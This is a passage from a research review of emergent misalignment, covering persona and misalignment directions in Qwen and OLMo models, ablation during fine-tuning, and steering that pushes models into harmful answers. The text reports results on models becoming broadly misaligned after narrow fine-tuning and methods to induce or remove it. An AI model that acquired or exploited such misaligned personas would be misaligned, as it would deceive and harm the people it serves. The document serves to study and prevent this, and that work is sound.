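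Nadaf also combined the four persona subspaces into a shared core of eight directions, which captured 89% to 94% of each domain's subspace. Some of this overlap is automatic because the core is built from those same subspaces. Even if the four subspaces were mutually orthogonal, with 16 dimensions in total, a core that kept eight of those dimensions would capture an average of 50% per subspace.

### Persona or style

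The style subspaces overlapped most, at 0.801. A high overlap is expected here because formal and casual writing differ in much the same way in medicine and in code. The overlap measures how little a contrast depends on the domain, so it can't be used to determine whether the persona result is just a weaker style result.

For example, suppose the two planes from the worked example are the persona planes for medicine and code, and the style plane contains the fourth and fifth axes in both domains. The overlap between the medicine and code planes is then 1 for style and only 0.5 for persona, yet both persona planes have an overlap of 0 with the style plane.

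Nadaf therefore compared the shared persona core with the shared style core:

$$X = \frac{1}{8}\,\bigl\lVert U_{\text{persona}}^{\top}U_{\text{style}}\bigr\rVert_F^2 .$$

This containment score would be 1 if every persona direction lay inside the style core. It was 0.182, meaning that about 82% of the persona core lies outside the style core. The score against the topic core was 0.097. Before the run, Nadaf had decided to count persona as distinct from style only if the style score fell below 0.30 and persona's overlap between domains was more than twice that score. Both conditions held.

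Persona and style are still far from independent, since the containment score expected by chance is 0.00156. The score also weights all eight directions equally, and only one or two of them overlap substantially with style. If one of these is the leading persona direction, style could account for much of the original differences despite the low score. In an extreme case, the two cores would share one direction completely and the other seven would be at right angles, giving a score of $1/8 = 0.125$. If the shared direction carried half of the squared length of the persona differences, style would account for that half.

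Distinct directions can also have similar effects. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) extracted directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found that they differed. Safety refusals were closer to one another than to refusals based on the model's limited abilities. But steering along the different directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Researchers therefore have to intervene on a persona subspace to find out what it does.

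### Removing and adding the subspace

Nadaf's interventions adapt an experiment from research on refusal. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found one difference-of-means direction per chat model that affected refusal. Ablating it at every layer disabled the model's ability to refuse harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. The paper made both changes while running a finished model. Nadaf instead removed the subspace throughout fine-tuning to see whether misalignment could form without it.

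The interventions use a version of the subspace with up to four separate directions at each of layers 18, 24 and 30. The overlap and containment scores describe the version pooled over 24 layers, so they apply to the per-layer version only indirectly. Nadaf projected the per-layer directions out of the activations at every token on every training pass, which also stopped gradients from flowing back along those directions to earlier layers. Nadaf switched the projection off before testing the model.

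The main fine-tune used LoRA to train the model on 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice. A larger Qwen model then scored the fine-tuned model's answers to 83 questions for alignment and coherence, each from 0 to 100. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. Answers about the fine-tune's subject did not count.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Comparison |
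|---|---|---|
| Removing the subspace during fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.7% with no intervention; 27.5% removing a random subspace |
| The same, over two passes through the data | 0.02% | 25.3% with no intervention |
| The same, with reckless sports advice | 0.0% | 25.9% with no intervention |
| Removing the subspace after fine-tuning | 17.7% | 27.9% with no intervention; 28.2% removing a random subspace |
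| Removing the subspace from the weight gradients | 26.6% | 26.7% with unfiltered gradients |
| Adding the leading direction to the original model | up to 45.4% | 0.0% adding a random vector of the same length |

**During fine-tuning.** The drop to zero doesn't depend on the exact cut-off for misalignment. This matters because the judge scored more than four-fifths of the ordinary fine-tune's answers either 20 or 30, just on either side of the cut-off. The average alignment score was 34.0 for the ordinary fine-tune, 34.8 with a random subspace removed and 93.4 with the persona subspace removed.

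The closest precedent is concept ablation fine-tuning. In *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) also projected directions out of the activations throughout fine-tuning. They found candidate directions by comparing the starting model with a finished misaligned one, then interpreted the candidates to choose which to remove. Nadaf's version doesn't need a misaligned model beforehand. Nadaf reports that concept ablation fine-tuning reduced misalignment roughly tenfold, though the reduction varied considerably.

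A complete projection also seems harder to evade than a penalty. When Chen and colleagues penalised movement along a trait vector during fine-tuning, the model recovered the trait by representing it along other directions. Nadaf's model showed no such recovery on a second pass through the data.

Steering the original model used only the leading direction at each of the three layers, with strength expressed as a fraction of a typical activation's length. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0.3% at a strength of 0.15 to 5.6% at 0.20, 19.8% at 0.25 and 45.4% at 0.30, and at least 98% of answers were coherent at these strengths. At 0.50, only 4.7% were coherent. The 45.4% at 0.30 exceeds the fine-tuned model's 27.7%, and it becomes 58.3% if every answer has equal weight and answers about finance and the other training subjects are included.

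Removing the subspace after fine-tuning, when the model was already misaligned, eliminated only about a third of its misalignment (uncertainty range 17% to 52%). The model may have had other ways of producing bad behaviour by then, or removing the subspace may be less effective at this stage. Nadaf's data can't distinguish between these explanations.

Drake and Eberstadt got a somewhat better result by removing a model's own direction, which halved its misalignment. Removing random directions from the same model had almost no effect. Their prompt-built direction is more comparable to Nadaf's subspace, but removing it didn't help. They could test it properly only at the last layer, because removing it at every layer made the model incoherent, so they draw no conclusion about whether the model depended on it.

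Nadaf also prevented the weight updates from writing along the subspace, which made no difference to misalignment. This is compatible with the first result because a model can move its activations along a direction without writing to it directly. For example, fine-tuning might teach one layer to write along an axis $y$, and a later layer might already convert activity along $y$ into activity along the persona direction $x$. Blocking updates along $x$ would then change nothing, but deleting $x$ from the activations would still stop the behaviour.

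Updates along the subspace can still have some effect. When Nadaf kept only that part of each update and discarded the rest, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 11.5% of the time. The weights can therefore write misalignment along the subspace, but they don't have to. (In these runs, LoRA trained only two types of weight matrix, so the results are comparable with each other but not directly with the main fine-tune.)

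Editing the original model's weights was no more successful. After Nadaf removed the subspace from the outputs of six weight matrices, the model began to favour misaligned answers at the same steering strength as before. About 97% of the subspace found in a second extraction lay inside the one that the edit was meant to remove. The edit blocked only some of the contributions to that subspace, because the model's other layers add to the same residual stream.

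### The first step of fine-tuning

Nadaf also examined the first weight update. For 75 questions, Nadaf paired misaligned answers with aligned answers of similar length and measured how the update would change their relative probability. The first update on insecure code favoured the misaligned answers slightly more than the first update on the same code with an educational explanation (cosine 0.0192 versus 0.0178), and did so on 69% of the questions. This suggests that the implied intent of the code matters from the start of training. But the cosine was higher for an update on harmless chat data (0.0233) and for one on insecure code paired with the wrong requests (0.0316), so a high cosine alone doesn't indicate bad data. The first update also predicted which questions' answers would shift most during the rest of training ($r \approx 0.79$). Most of this correlation reflects how easily the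 answers to each question shift, since the first update on one dataset predicted the effects of training on the other almost as well. The test doesn't use the persona subspace, so it supports an early response to intent without showing that the response involves the subspace.

### Does fine-tuning recruit the subspace?

Nadaf's explanation of emergent misalignment is similar to the persona selection model. On this account, the training data is evidence about its author, and a model that represents authors compactly will change its default author in every domain at once. The rival account is that training on bad examples gradually adds up to general misalignment, without involving any representation of an author.

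The speed of the change favours Nadaf's account. A quarter of the way through training, the ordinary fine-tune gave misaligned answers 30.0% of the time, slightly more than at the end. Three separately trained fine-tunes, on medical, financial and sports advice, also shifted the model's activations in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90 compared with 0.11 for random updates of the same kind. The most direct evidence of recruitment would be how much of each shift lies inside the persona subspace, which this comparison doesn't measure.

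Another test gave mixed results. If the model infers an author, bad advice in four fields should be stronger evidence about that author than the same amount in one. Nadaf held the total amount of text constant and measured the log-probability of misaligned answers. Training on four fields together raised it by 12.6 units more than adding four separately trained weight updates did. When the measure also included the probability of the aligned answers, the difference reversed to −9.2. The four-field model gave misaligned answers 26.9% of the time, not reliably more than the single-field average of 15.4%. A model trained on just code and finance gave them 41.0% of the time.

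The main difficulty is that the projection also removed the behaviour the fine-tune was supposed to teach. The model fine-tuned normally gave reckless answers to 90.2% of questions in the field it was trained on, while the model trained without the subspace gave no reckless answers. This may be unavoidable, since being a reckless financial adviser is part of the character. But the result doesn't show whether the projection removed something specific to misalignment or the ability to represent characters at all.

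Under the same projection, a model trained on good medical advice kept its trained behaviour in 100% of answers, but this doesn't settle the matter either. Nadaf measured the behaviour with the same alignment score, counting low scores as success for the bad fine-tune and high scores as success for the good one, so anything that raises alignment in general will produce this pattern. Nadaf had a better test, a set of 120 prompts that check whether a model can still write villains' dialogue or explain malware, but didn't run it on the model trained on good advice.

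*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) makes this gap more important. It proposes that harmful fine-tuning both moves the assistant towards a darker character and degrades the model's ability to keep characters distinct. The paper has models fill in a questionnaire while playing various personas, and compares harmful fine-tunes with harmless ones. A similar questionnaire could show whether Nadaf's projection left the range of characters intact.

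There is some evidence that removing a persona direction can reduce misalignment without removing the narrow skill being trained. By Nadaf's account, Drake and Eberstadt removed a persona direction throughout a LoRA fine-tune on insecure code, which cut misaligned answers from 4.75% to 1.6%, compared with 4.4% for random directions, and the model kept its narrow coding skill. However, the starting rate was much lower, and writing insecure code may depend less on character than giving reckless advice does.

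The projection might also have worked like Chen and colleagues' "vaccine", by supplying part of the shift towards misalignment itself. Nadaf oriented the subspace so that positive values point towards misalignment, and the original model's value is negative. Setting it to zero during training therefore moves the activations towards misalignment.

It is unclear whether the shift is large enough to have this effect. Adding the leading direction to the original model at a strength of 0.10 produced no misaligned answers. Testing the finished model with the projection still on would help, because if it then gave reckless financial advice, it must have learned to do so in training. Nadaf lists no run with this test.

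The random control is also weak. A random four-dimensional subspace contains on average only 0.08% of an activation's squared length, far less than the persona subspace, so removing it hardly changes anything. A fair comparison would remove another subspace that the model uses as heavily, which Nadaf acknowledges not having done. All three training runs also used the same randomly drawn subspace.

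According to Nadaf, when Casademunt and colleagues removed the leading principal components without first selecting them by meaning, misalignment disappeared but the model also failed at the task it was supposed to learn. Nadaf observed the same two effects, so removing any heavily used set of directions might have had a similar result, whether or not they represent a persona.

The injection results are harder to explain this way. A random vector of the same length caused no misalignment at any strength up to 0.30, and general damage to the model would be unlikely to produce fluent, harmful answers. The results are good evidence that the leading direction causes misaligned behaviour, though they don't show that a fine-tune has to use it.

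The subspace may represent the harmfulness of advice more than the identity of its author. Every persona prompt contrasted harmful guidance with helpful guidance, and the main fine-tune consisted of harmful guidance. None of the style and topic controls contrasted two equally well-meaning characters, such as a cheerful writer and a gloomy one.

Nadaf tested one alternative explanation, that the projection weakens the assistant's character. The subspace has a mean cosine of 0.565 with the model's assistant direction, so the two share about a third of a unit vector's squared length. After Nadaf took out the part along the assistant direction, removing the rest of the subspace during fine-tuning still gave 0.0% misaligned answers, so the overlap isn't responsible for the result. But an assistant direction leaves out whatever the assistant has in common with the characters it plays, and the test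 doesn't rule out damage to that common part.

Nadaf's measurements all come from a single-author study of one 14-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned with LoRA. The strongest results concern reckless financial and sports advice. Insecure code didn't make this size of model more misaligned than educational code did. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) offers broader support, using sparse autoencoders on four open models. Misaligned fine-tuning strengthened features related to jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and the assistant's identity. Steering single features made aligned models give up to 62% misaligned answers, and brought the rate in misaligned models close to its original level. The general pattern extends beyond Nadaf's model, but there is much less support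 for the claim that misalignment can't form without a particular subspace.

### Pretraining or post-training

The order of the steps in Nadaf's experiment shows that the subspace existed before the narrow fine-tune, but not whether pretraining or post-training produced it. Post-training could have built or sharpened the structure behind the subspace's overlap with the assistant direction, but both stages could equally have drawn that structure from human text.

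Nadaf says the most valuable missing experiment is to extract the subspace again from a base model or from checkpoints during post-training. Contrastive teacher forcing suits this experiment because a base model would only have to read the answers, not play a character on request. Every checkpoint could read the same answers, so differences between the subspaces couldn't come from differences in what each model wrote. Finding a matching subspace in the base version of Qwen2.5-14B would show that the structure existed before post-training. It wouldn't show that the structure came from ordinary human writing, because Qwen's pretraining included instruction data.

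Vetter and colleagues tested whether human-written text alone could cause emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on human-written documents did not reliably cause it, but fine-tuning on synthetic instruction-response pairs made from the same content did, even across models. A model may have learned about malicious authors from human text but still need conversational examples before its assistant takes on their character.

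## Moving a persona direction between base and instruct models

Nadaf's experiment left open whether the persona subspace existed before post-training. Drake and Eberstadt had both the base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5-32B, so they could look for a misalignment direction in a model with no post-training and add a direction from one version to the activations of the other. They mainly studied how the training method affects emergent misalignment, and their findings complicate the idea of a single persona that existed before post-training.

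They fine-tuned both the base and instruct models on Betley and colleagues' 6,000 examples of insecure code, and separately on safe answers to the same coding requests. They used plain text without chat markers so that both models received identical input. Each fine-tuned model then answered Betley and colleagues' eight questions 100 times each. A larger Qwen model rated the answers using Nadaf's cut-offs. One of the researchers also rated 200 answers without seeing the Qwen model's ratings, and agreed with it on 176.

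### Two ways to build the direction

Drake and Eberstadt took their main direction from models that had already become misaligned. They sorted the answers of a LoRA model trained on insecure code into misaligned and aligned groups, then took the difference between the two groups' average activations at layers 49 to 53 of 64. I call this the fine-tune direction.

This method uses only text the models wrote, but it needs a finished misaligned model. It also relies on few examples (as few as 38 misaligned answers), all responses to the eight questions later used for testing.

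To check that the direction was more than a description of those answers, Drake and Eberstadt built a second one by contrastive prompting of the untouched instruct model, using Chen and colleagues' prompts and questions for "evil". Filtering left 479 evil answers and 996 ethical ones. They used no fine-tuned model and none of the eight questions to build this second direction. They recorded their predictions for it before running the tests, but in their own repository rather than a public registry.

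The two directions have a raw cosine of 0.35 to 0.55, depending on which training run supplied the fine-tune direction. After whitening, the cosine falls to 0.07 to 0.17. An unrelated control direction scored slightly below zero, so the overlap is probably real, but most of each direction is not shared with the other.

### Reading the persona in the base model

Drake and Eberstadt first tested the direction's origin by checking whether the base model's activations distinguish misaligned answers from aligned ones. They re-expressed the fine-tune direction in the base model's activations and scored each answer by how far it lay along the resulting direction. They summarised the scores with the AUC, the share of misaligned–aligned pairs in which the misaligned answer scores higher. For example, if three misaligned answers score 5, 3 and 2, and three aligned answers score 4, 1 and 0, the misaligned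 answer scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUC is $7/9 \approx 0.78$. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

The base model's AUC was about 0.89, ranging from 0.84 to 0.93 across four training runs. As in Lu and colleagues' reading test with Gemma, the answers already express the persona, so the result doesn't show that the base model would use the same representation to write such answers itself.

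### Matching the directions

Drake and Eberstadt compared the fine-tune directions from the base and instruct versions. The two directions had a raw cosine similarity of about 0.80 and a whitened cosine similarity of 0.31.

A small example shows how whitening can make such a difference. Suppose activations have two coordinates. The first has a standard deviation of 10 across ordinary answers, and the second has a standard deviation of 1. The directions $(10,1)$ and $(10,-1)$ then have a raw cosine of

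$$\frac{100-1}{100+1} \approx 0.98 .$$

Whitening divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, which turns the directions into $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. These are at right angles. Before whitening, the directions were similar only because they shared a component along the coordinate where answers in general vary a lot.

For the real activations, Drake and Eberstadt estimated the covariance matrix separately within the misaligned and aligned answers, so that the difference between the two groups wouldn't count as background variation. They also blended the estimate with a simpler matrix, a standard precaution when there are too few samples for the number of dimensions. The cosine stayed between 0.31 and 0.32 across the blends they tried.

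For comparison, directions from separate LoRA runs on the same insecure code matched one another at 0.75 to 0.84. A value of 0.31 therefore indicates that the two directions share a component but are not the same. The match is also ambiguous evidence about origin, because some of the overlap could come from both versions having trained on the same insecure code before the extraction and answered the same eight questions.

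### The transplant

The cross-model transplant avoids part of this problem. Drake and Eberstadt took the fine-tune direction from the instruct line and added it to the activations of the base model, which had never trained on insecure code or gone through post-training, so the two models shared only pretraining. Averaged over three training runs, the base model gave misaligned answers 2.83% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for random directions of the same length. A fourth run produced only one misaligned answer among 251 coherent prose answers, too few to estimate a direction, so Drake and Eberstadt excluded it.

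The table shows the larger run from a separate training seed and the other combinations they tried. "Held-out" refers to 20 questions from Chen and colleagues that were not used to build either direction.

| Model receiving the direction | Direction | Questions | Misaligned answers | Random direction | No direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | fine-tune, from the instruct line | Betley's eight | 3.55% | 0.90% | 0.55% |
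| Base | fine-tune, from the instruct line | held-out | 6.3% | 3.4% | 3.8% |
| Base | prompt-built | Betley's eight | 3.88% | 0.88% | 0.25% |
| Base | prompt-built | held-out | 7.50% | 2.62% | 3.75% |
| Instruct, fine-tuned on secure code | fine-tune, from the base line | Betley's eight | 3.35% | 0.05% | 0.15% |
| Instruct, fine-tuned on secure code | prompt-built | Betley's eight | 1.12% | 0.00% | 0.12% |
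| Instruct, untouched | prompt-built | Betley's eight | 11.50% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Instruct, untouched | fine-tune | Betley's eight | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The effects in the base model are small but fairly convincing. The misaligned answers were spread over all eight questions, and adding a direction for sentiment produced only 0.38% misaligned answers. The held-out result matters most for the fine-tune direction, because it shows that the direction also works on questions it didn't come from. However, the base model already gives misaligned answers to 3.8% of the held-out questions without the direction, and adding it less than doubles that rate.

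The prompt-built direction is cleaner evidence about origin because no misaligned fine-tune contributed to it. Its effect on the base model means that the model's later layers could already turn it into misaligned text before post-training. But the direction still comes from a post-trained model. Drake and Eberstadt couldn't build a fine-tune direction from the raw base model because it gives too few misaligned answers. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested the reverse transfer and found that vectors from base checkpoints also steer instruct models.

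Steering vectors unrelated to personas also transfer partially between base and instruct models. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained steering vectors to improve performance at maths. Vectors trained on the instruct version of Llama-3.1-8B gave the base version 28% of the gain it got from vectors trained on the base version itself. Post-training seems to leave much of the activation space in place, so a direction for almost any behaviour might keep some of its effect in the other model.

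Drake and Eberstadt conclude only that the persona predates post-training, not that it comes from human writing.

### One persona or several

If every harmful fine-tune drew on the same persona, the fine-tune directions from different datasets should be similar. Drake and Eberstadt compared four of them, from insecure code and from bad medical, financial and sports advice. They used the base model's activations and whitened the cosines:

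| | Medical | Financial | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Code** | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| **Medical** | | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| **Financial** | | | 0.04 |

All six values were above those for an unrelated direction, but even the highest was far below the 0.75 to 0.84 between repeated runs on the same code dataset. Recomputing the match between code and medical advice with other training runs gave values from 0.18 to 0.30. The paper describes the persona as a partly shared subspace in which each dataset has a largely distinct direction. The code direction came from a LoRA model and the other three from full fine-tuning, but this doesn't explain the pattern, since the strongest match is between directions from different methods.

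This looks very different from the common core that Nadaf found across the same four subjects, but the two experiments measured different things. Nadaf used one unmodified model, contrasted a reckless writer with a careful one in nearly the same way for each subject, and didn't whiten the results. Drake and Eberstadt compared the results of four separate fine-tunes. A model could have a general representation of a reckless writer and still become misaligned in a somewhat different way after each fine-tune.

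Whitening doesn't explain all of the disagreement, because Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used raw cosines in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* and still found that some directions were nearly orthogonal. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the directions from medical and financial advice had an average cosine of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had −0.04. They suspected that the format of the training data caused the difference, so they rewrote the bad medical advice as code with the same content. In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the direction from the rewritten data had a cosine of only 0.46 with the original direction. Across the models and datasets they tested, changing the format from advice to code reduced misalignment by about half on average.

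Format could explain why Soligo and colleagues found such similar directions among models fine-tuned on advice. But that explanation doesn't fit Drake and Eberstadt's numbers, in which code matches medical advice better than any two kinds of advice match each other. The two studies used different models and a different metric, so it isn't clear which difference matters.

Shared components may also matter more than shared directions. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* found three attention heads that ranked among the top five in all three of its advice fine-tunes of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Replacing these heads' outputs in one fine-tune with those from another restored 59% to 119% of the original heads' effect on the model's preference for misaligned answers. This is good evidence of a common mechanism for the three kinds of advice, although it comes from nine prompts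 and doesn't cover insecure code.

### The instruct model resists one direction

The last two rows of the transplant table are the hardest to reconcile with a single persona. The untouched instruct model responded strongly to the prompt-built direction and not at all to the fine-tune direction when both were injected at the same length. On the held-out questions, the fine-tune direction produced one misaligned answer in 800. Increasing its strength by 50% raised misalignment to only 1%, while the share of coherent answers fell to 38%.

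Drake and Eberstadt suggest that the fine-tune direction contains components specific to the insecure-code fine-tune, which the original instruct model doesn't process as misalignment. They haven't tested this, and the explanation would also have to cover why the direction works on the base model, which never had that fine-tune either. Post-training may have changed how the later layers use the direction. Such a change can't be a general resistance to misalignment directions, because the prompt-built direction works so well.

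The two directions also differ under ablation. In the instruct model misaligned by full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, removing the model's own direction from the most effective group of layers cut misaligned answers from about 21% to 10%. Removing it from every layer cut them to 3.1% but damaged coherence. Removing the insecure-code direction brought no such reduction, and removing the prompt-built direction raised the rate to 27.3%.

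Li and colleagues saw a larger rise in Olmo. Their medical model gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction lowered this to 1.30%, while removing the direction from an insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. The rate may have risen because the model's activations lie on the aligned side of the insecure-code direction, so setting that component to zero pushes them towards misalignment.

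So a direction can cause misalignment in several models even if a particular misaligned model doesn't rely on it. In a related argument based on behaviour, Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment isn't a wholesale switch to an evil persona. They found that fine-tuned models behaved worst on questions that resembled their training data, whereas models with an evil system prompt showed no such consistent pattern.

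### LoRA and full fine-tuning

The training method also affects whether a model becomes misaligned at all. The rates for code below combine four training runs, and the rates for medical advice come from one.

| Training data | LoRA, base | LoRA, instruct | Full, base | Full, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 1.84% | 3.41% | 0.06% | 0.34% |
| Bad medical advice | 28.5% | 25.1% | 21.25% | 22.12% |
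| Good medical advice | 0.38% | 0.25% | 0.88% | 1.00% |

The base-model columns show that training on bad medical advice made the base model broadly misaligned, as did training on insecure code with LoRA, so the effect doesn't require prior post-training.

When Drake and Eberstadt trained models on insecure code using the same software and learning rate for both methods, LoRA still produced more misalignment than full fine-tuning (3.50% against 0.12% in the instruct model). However, LoRA failed to produce misalignment in one of five instruct runs.

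The size of the gap depends partly on which answers are counted. Fully fine-tuned models often answer ordinary questions in code, which seldom contains anything the judge would call misaligned. In the three instruct runs for which the paper gives both figures, LoRA produced about ten times as many misaligned answers overall. Among coherent prose answers, LoRA's misalignment rate was only about twice as high; the rates work out to roughly 6.8% for LoRA and 3.4% for full fine-tuning. The 3.4% figure is very uncertain because it comes from only 12 misaligned answers. Other checks favour a real difference. In one, a full fine-tune at a lower learning rate produced 429 coherent prose answers, of which 1.6% were misaligned.

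LoRA training on insecure code also moved the instruct model's average activation towards the fine-tune direction (cosine 0.11), while full fine-tuning moved it away (−0.10). On a separate set of answers unrelated to misalignment, both methods moved it away, and full fine-tuning moved it further. The difference between the methods is therefore more reliable than whether either one moves the model towards or away from the direction. LoRA's weight changes also wrote along the fine-tune direction 3.7 times as much as expected by chance, compared with 1.4 times for full fine-tuning. Drake and Eberstadt had predicted the same concentration along the prompt-built direction but didn't find it.

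They interpret these results as LoRA "recruiting" an existing persona. This is compatible with the finding in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that LoRA adds prominent new directions to the weight matrices, while full fine-tuning mostly adjusts existing ones. A new direction in the weights can change activations along a direction that existed before fine-tuning.

The rate of misaligned answers also varied with LoRA rank. At the standard learning rate, it fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. At a lower learning rate the order reversed, because the rank-1 model hadn't learned to write code at all. Higher ranks also fit the training data better, so the trend reflects how much the model has learned as well as the rank.

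### Steering away during training

Subtracting a misalignment direction during training can leave a model more misaligned, even though adding the direction also makes a model worse. Drake and Eberstadt subtracted the medical model's misalignment direction at layers 38 to 40 throughout full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, then stopped subtracting it before testing. This raised misaligned answers from about 19% to 28%, while subtracting a random direction lowered them to 12.0%. In the 7-billion-parameter model, subtracting the misalignment direction raised them from 24.2% to 49.7%.

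A toy calculation shows why this can happen. Suppose the model's activations start at 0 along the direction, and the model fits the bad advice best when they are at 2. Ordinary training moves them to 2. If the researchers subtract 1 throughout training, the weights have to learn a shift of 3 to reach 2, so the activations are at 3 when the steering stops. Adding 1 during training would instead leave them at 1, which is how Chen and colleagues' "vaccine" works.

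Ablation instead removes the direction entirely. In the experiment that Nadaf cites, ablating the direction throughout LoRA training on insecure code reduced misaligned answers to between 0.75% and 1.62% in all three instruct runs. In the toy model, ablation holds the activations at 0 regardless of the weights, so learning a larger shift has no benefit.

Drake and Eberstadt conclude that removing the direction works for insecure code but can backfire for openly harmful advice. Their evidence that it can backfire comes from subtracting a fixed amount of the direction, not from ablating it. When Nadaf ablated a whole subspace while training on harmful financial and sports advice, misalignment disappeared. The results don't contradict each other, because Nadaf also used LoRA, a smaller model and several directions at once. Ablating the direction during a full fine-tune on medical advice would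 show whether the type of data or the type of intervention makes the difference.

Steering towards misalignment had no matching effect. When Drake and Eberstadt added the direction during full fine-tuning on insecure code, the finished models gave misaligned answers 0.50% of the time, the same as without steering.

### Distance and capacity

Drake and Eberstadt explain the overall pattern by how far the training task lies from general misalignment in the model's representations, and by the training method's capacity, or how freely it can change the model. In their account, insecure code is a distant task. A low-rank LoRA update has little capacity to learn it separately, so it uses the misaligned persona as a shortcut, while full fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn a dedicated solution without the persona. Bad medical advice lies close to general misalignment, so learning it by either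 method makes the model broadly misaligned.

To test the shortcut, the researchers nudged the instruct model along the fine-tune direction and measured how its loss on the training data changed. Nudging it towards misalignment lowered the loss on insecure code, with a slope of −0.52, while a random direction had almost no effect. But the slope for secure code was −0.37, and training on secure code causes hardly any misalignment, so most of the apparent benefit isn't specific to insecure code. After full fine-tuning, the slope on insecure code was almost zero, as the account predicts.

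Changing the apparent purpose of the code had a clearer effect. When the training prompts presented the insecure code as a requested security exercise, LoRA fine-tuning produced no misaligned answers in any of three instruct runs. Drake and Eberstadt take this to mean that the persona no longer helps the model predict the code. The result also fits the persona selection model, since the code no longer suggests a malicious author.

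The evidence for distance is weaker. Among fully fine-tuned models, misalignment didn't simply follow how harmful the training data looked. Sports advice was the most openly harmful but produced only 6.4% misaligned answers, compared with 13.9% for financial advice and 21.7% for medical advice. The size of the loss slope after training put the four datasets in the right order, but four items would fall into the right order by chance once in 24 tries. The slope also can only be measured after fine-tuning, so it can't yet be used as a forecast. The direct measure of distance barely separated medical advice from code.

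Li and colleagues offer some independent support. In 12 combinations of model and dataset, they measured how far each of 822 questions lay from the average training prompt before any fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the models gave more harmful answers to closer questions, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. The correlation looks stronger because they averaged the questions in groups of up to 20 and reported the best layer for each model. They also measured the distance from each question to the training data, whereas Drake and Eberstadt's account depends on the distance from the training data to general misalignment.

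GPT-4o is harder to explain, because fine-tuning on insecure code does misalign it. OpenAI hasn't said whether that fine-tuning changed all the weights. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that if it did, insecure code may lie closer to general misalignment in GPT-4o than in Qwen. Nobody outside OpenAI can measure that distance, and without a measurement the explanation could fit either result. Drake and Eberstadt's smaller Qwen models also showed little misalignment from insecure code at any LoRA rank, and Gemma-2-27B showed only a borderline effect. They name Llama-3 as the next family to test, because comparing the methods requires a model that LoRA clearly misaligns.

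## Persona vectors traced through pretraining

Drake and Eberstadt studied a base model that had finished pretraining, so they could not tell when during pretraining its misalignment direction had formed. The Allen Institute for AI publishes checkpoints from throughout the pretraining of its OLMo-3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the 7-billion-parameter version was trained on about 5.9 trillion tokens of ordinary pretraining text, then on 100 billion tokens of mid-training data that deliberately included instruction data, and finally on 50 billion tokens to improve its handling of long documents.

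Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors for four traits (evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor) at 17 checkpoints along this run. Eleven of the checkpoints fall within the first 210 billion tokens, less than 4% of the total, where they expected the most change. They repeated this on Apertus-8B, another open model, whose earliest released checkpoint comes after 210 billion of 15 trillion tokens, or 1.4% of pretraining.

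### A character description instead of a system prompt

Base models don't reliably follow system prompts like those in Chen and colleagues' method, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues replaced each prompt with the opening of a text. Each opening describes a man called Alex in the third person. In one evil version he "operates with a chillingly clear intent: to cause harm", and in its counterpart he is guided by a strong ethical compass. The description is followed by an unfinished sentence, such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside", and the model continues the text from there. This requires only next-token prediction, because a text that opens by describing a cruel man usually goes on to show him being cruel.

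The rest of the procedure is close to the original. Each trait has five pairs of descriptions and 20 unfinished sentences, and the model writes ten continuations for every combination. Base models don't reliably stop, so the researchers cut each continuation off at 64 tokens. GPT-4.1-mini scores each one for the trait and for coherence. Two people agreed with the judge's ranking in 91% of comparisons, though these were easy, since each paired a continuation scoring below 20 with one scoring above 70.

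For testing, the researchers used 20 new unfinished sentences without any description of Alex, so the vector alone had to supply the character. They added it at one layer $\ell$ to every token of the continuation:

$$h \leftarrow h + c\,\bar n_\ell(M)\,\hat v .$$

Here $\hat v$ is the persona vector scaled to length 1, $\bar n_\ell(M)$ is the average length of an activation at that layer in the model $M$ being steered, and $c$ is a chosen fraction. Scaling the push by $\bar n_\ell(M)$ matters because average activation length varies widely between checkpoints, especially early ones. Suppose it is 10 at one checkpoint and 40 at a later one. A fixed push of 5 would be half the average length at the first and an eighth at the second, so the later model would look harder to steer for reasons unrelated to personas. With $c = 0.5$, the pushes are 5 and 20, which are half the average length at each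 checkpoint.

The researchers set $c$ to 0.5 for three of the traits in OLMo-3 and to 0.3 for humour to keep the text coherent. They report the effect as $\Delta$, the average trait score with steering minus the average without it, on the judge's scale of 0 to 100.

### When each trait appears

At 4.2 billion tokens, the model couldn't write coherently enough to extract a vector for any of the four traits. At 8.4 billion, the continuations meant to show the evil trait were coherent but not evil. Three of the four vectors could first be extracted at 12.6 billion tokens, which the paper gives as 0.22% of pretraining, and all three steered the checkpoint they came from.

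| Tokens seen | Evil | Sycophantic | Impolite | Humorous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.6 billion | +9.7 | +12.1 | +16.9 | no vector |
| 21.0 billion | +8.7 (n.s.) | +8.8 (n.s.) | +13.6 | +1.2 (n.s.) |
| 83.9 billion | +18.6 | +7.6 (n.s.) | +25.6 | +5.3 |
| 415 billion | +15.6 | +42.5 | +27.1 | +4.7 |
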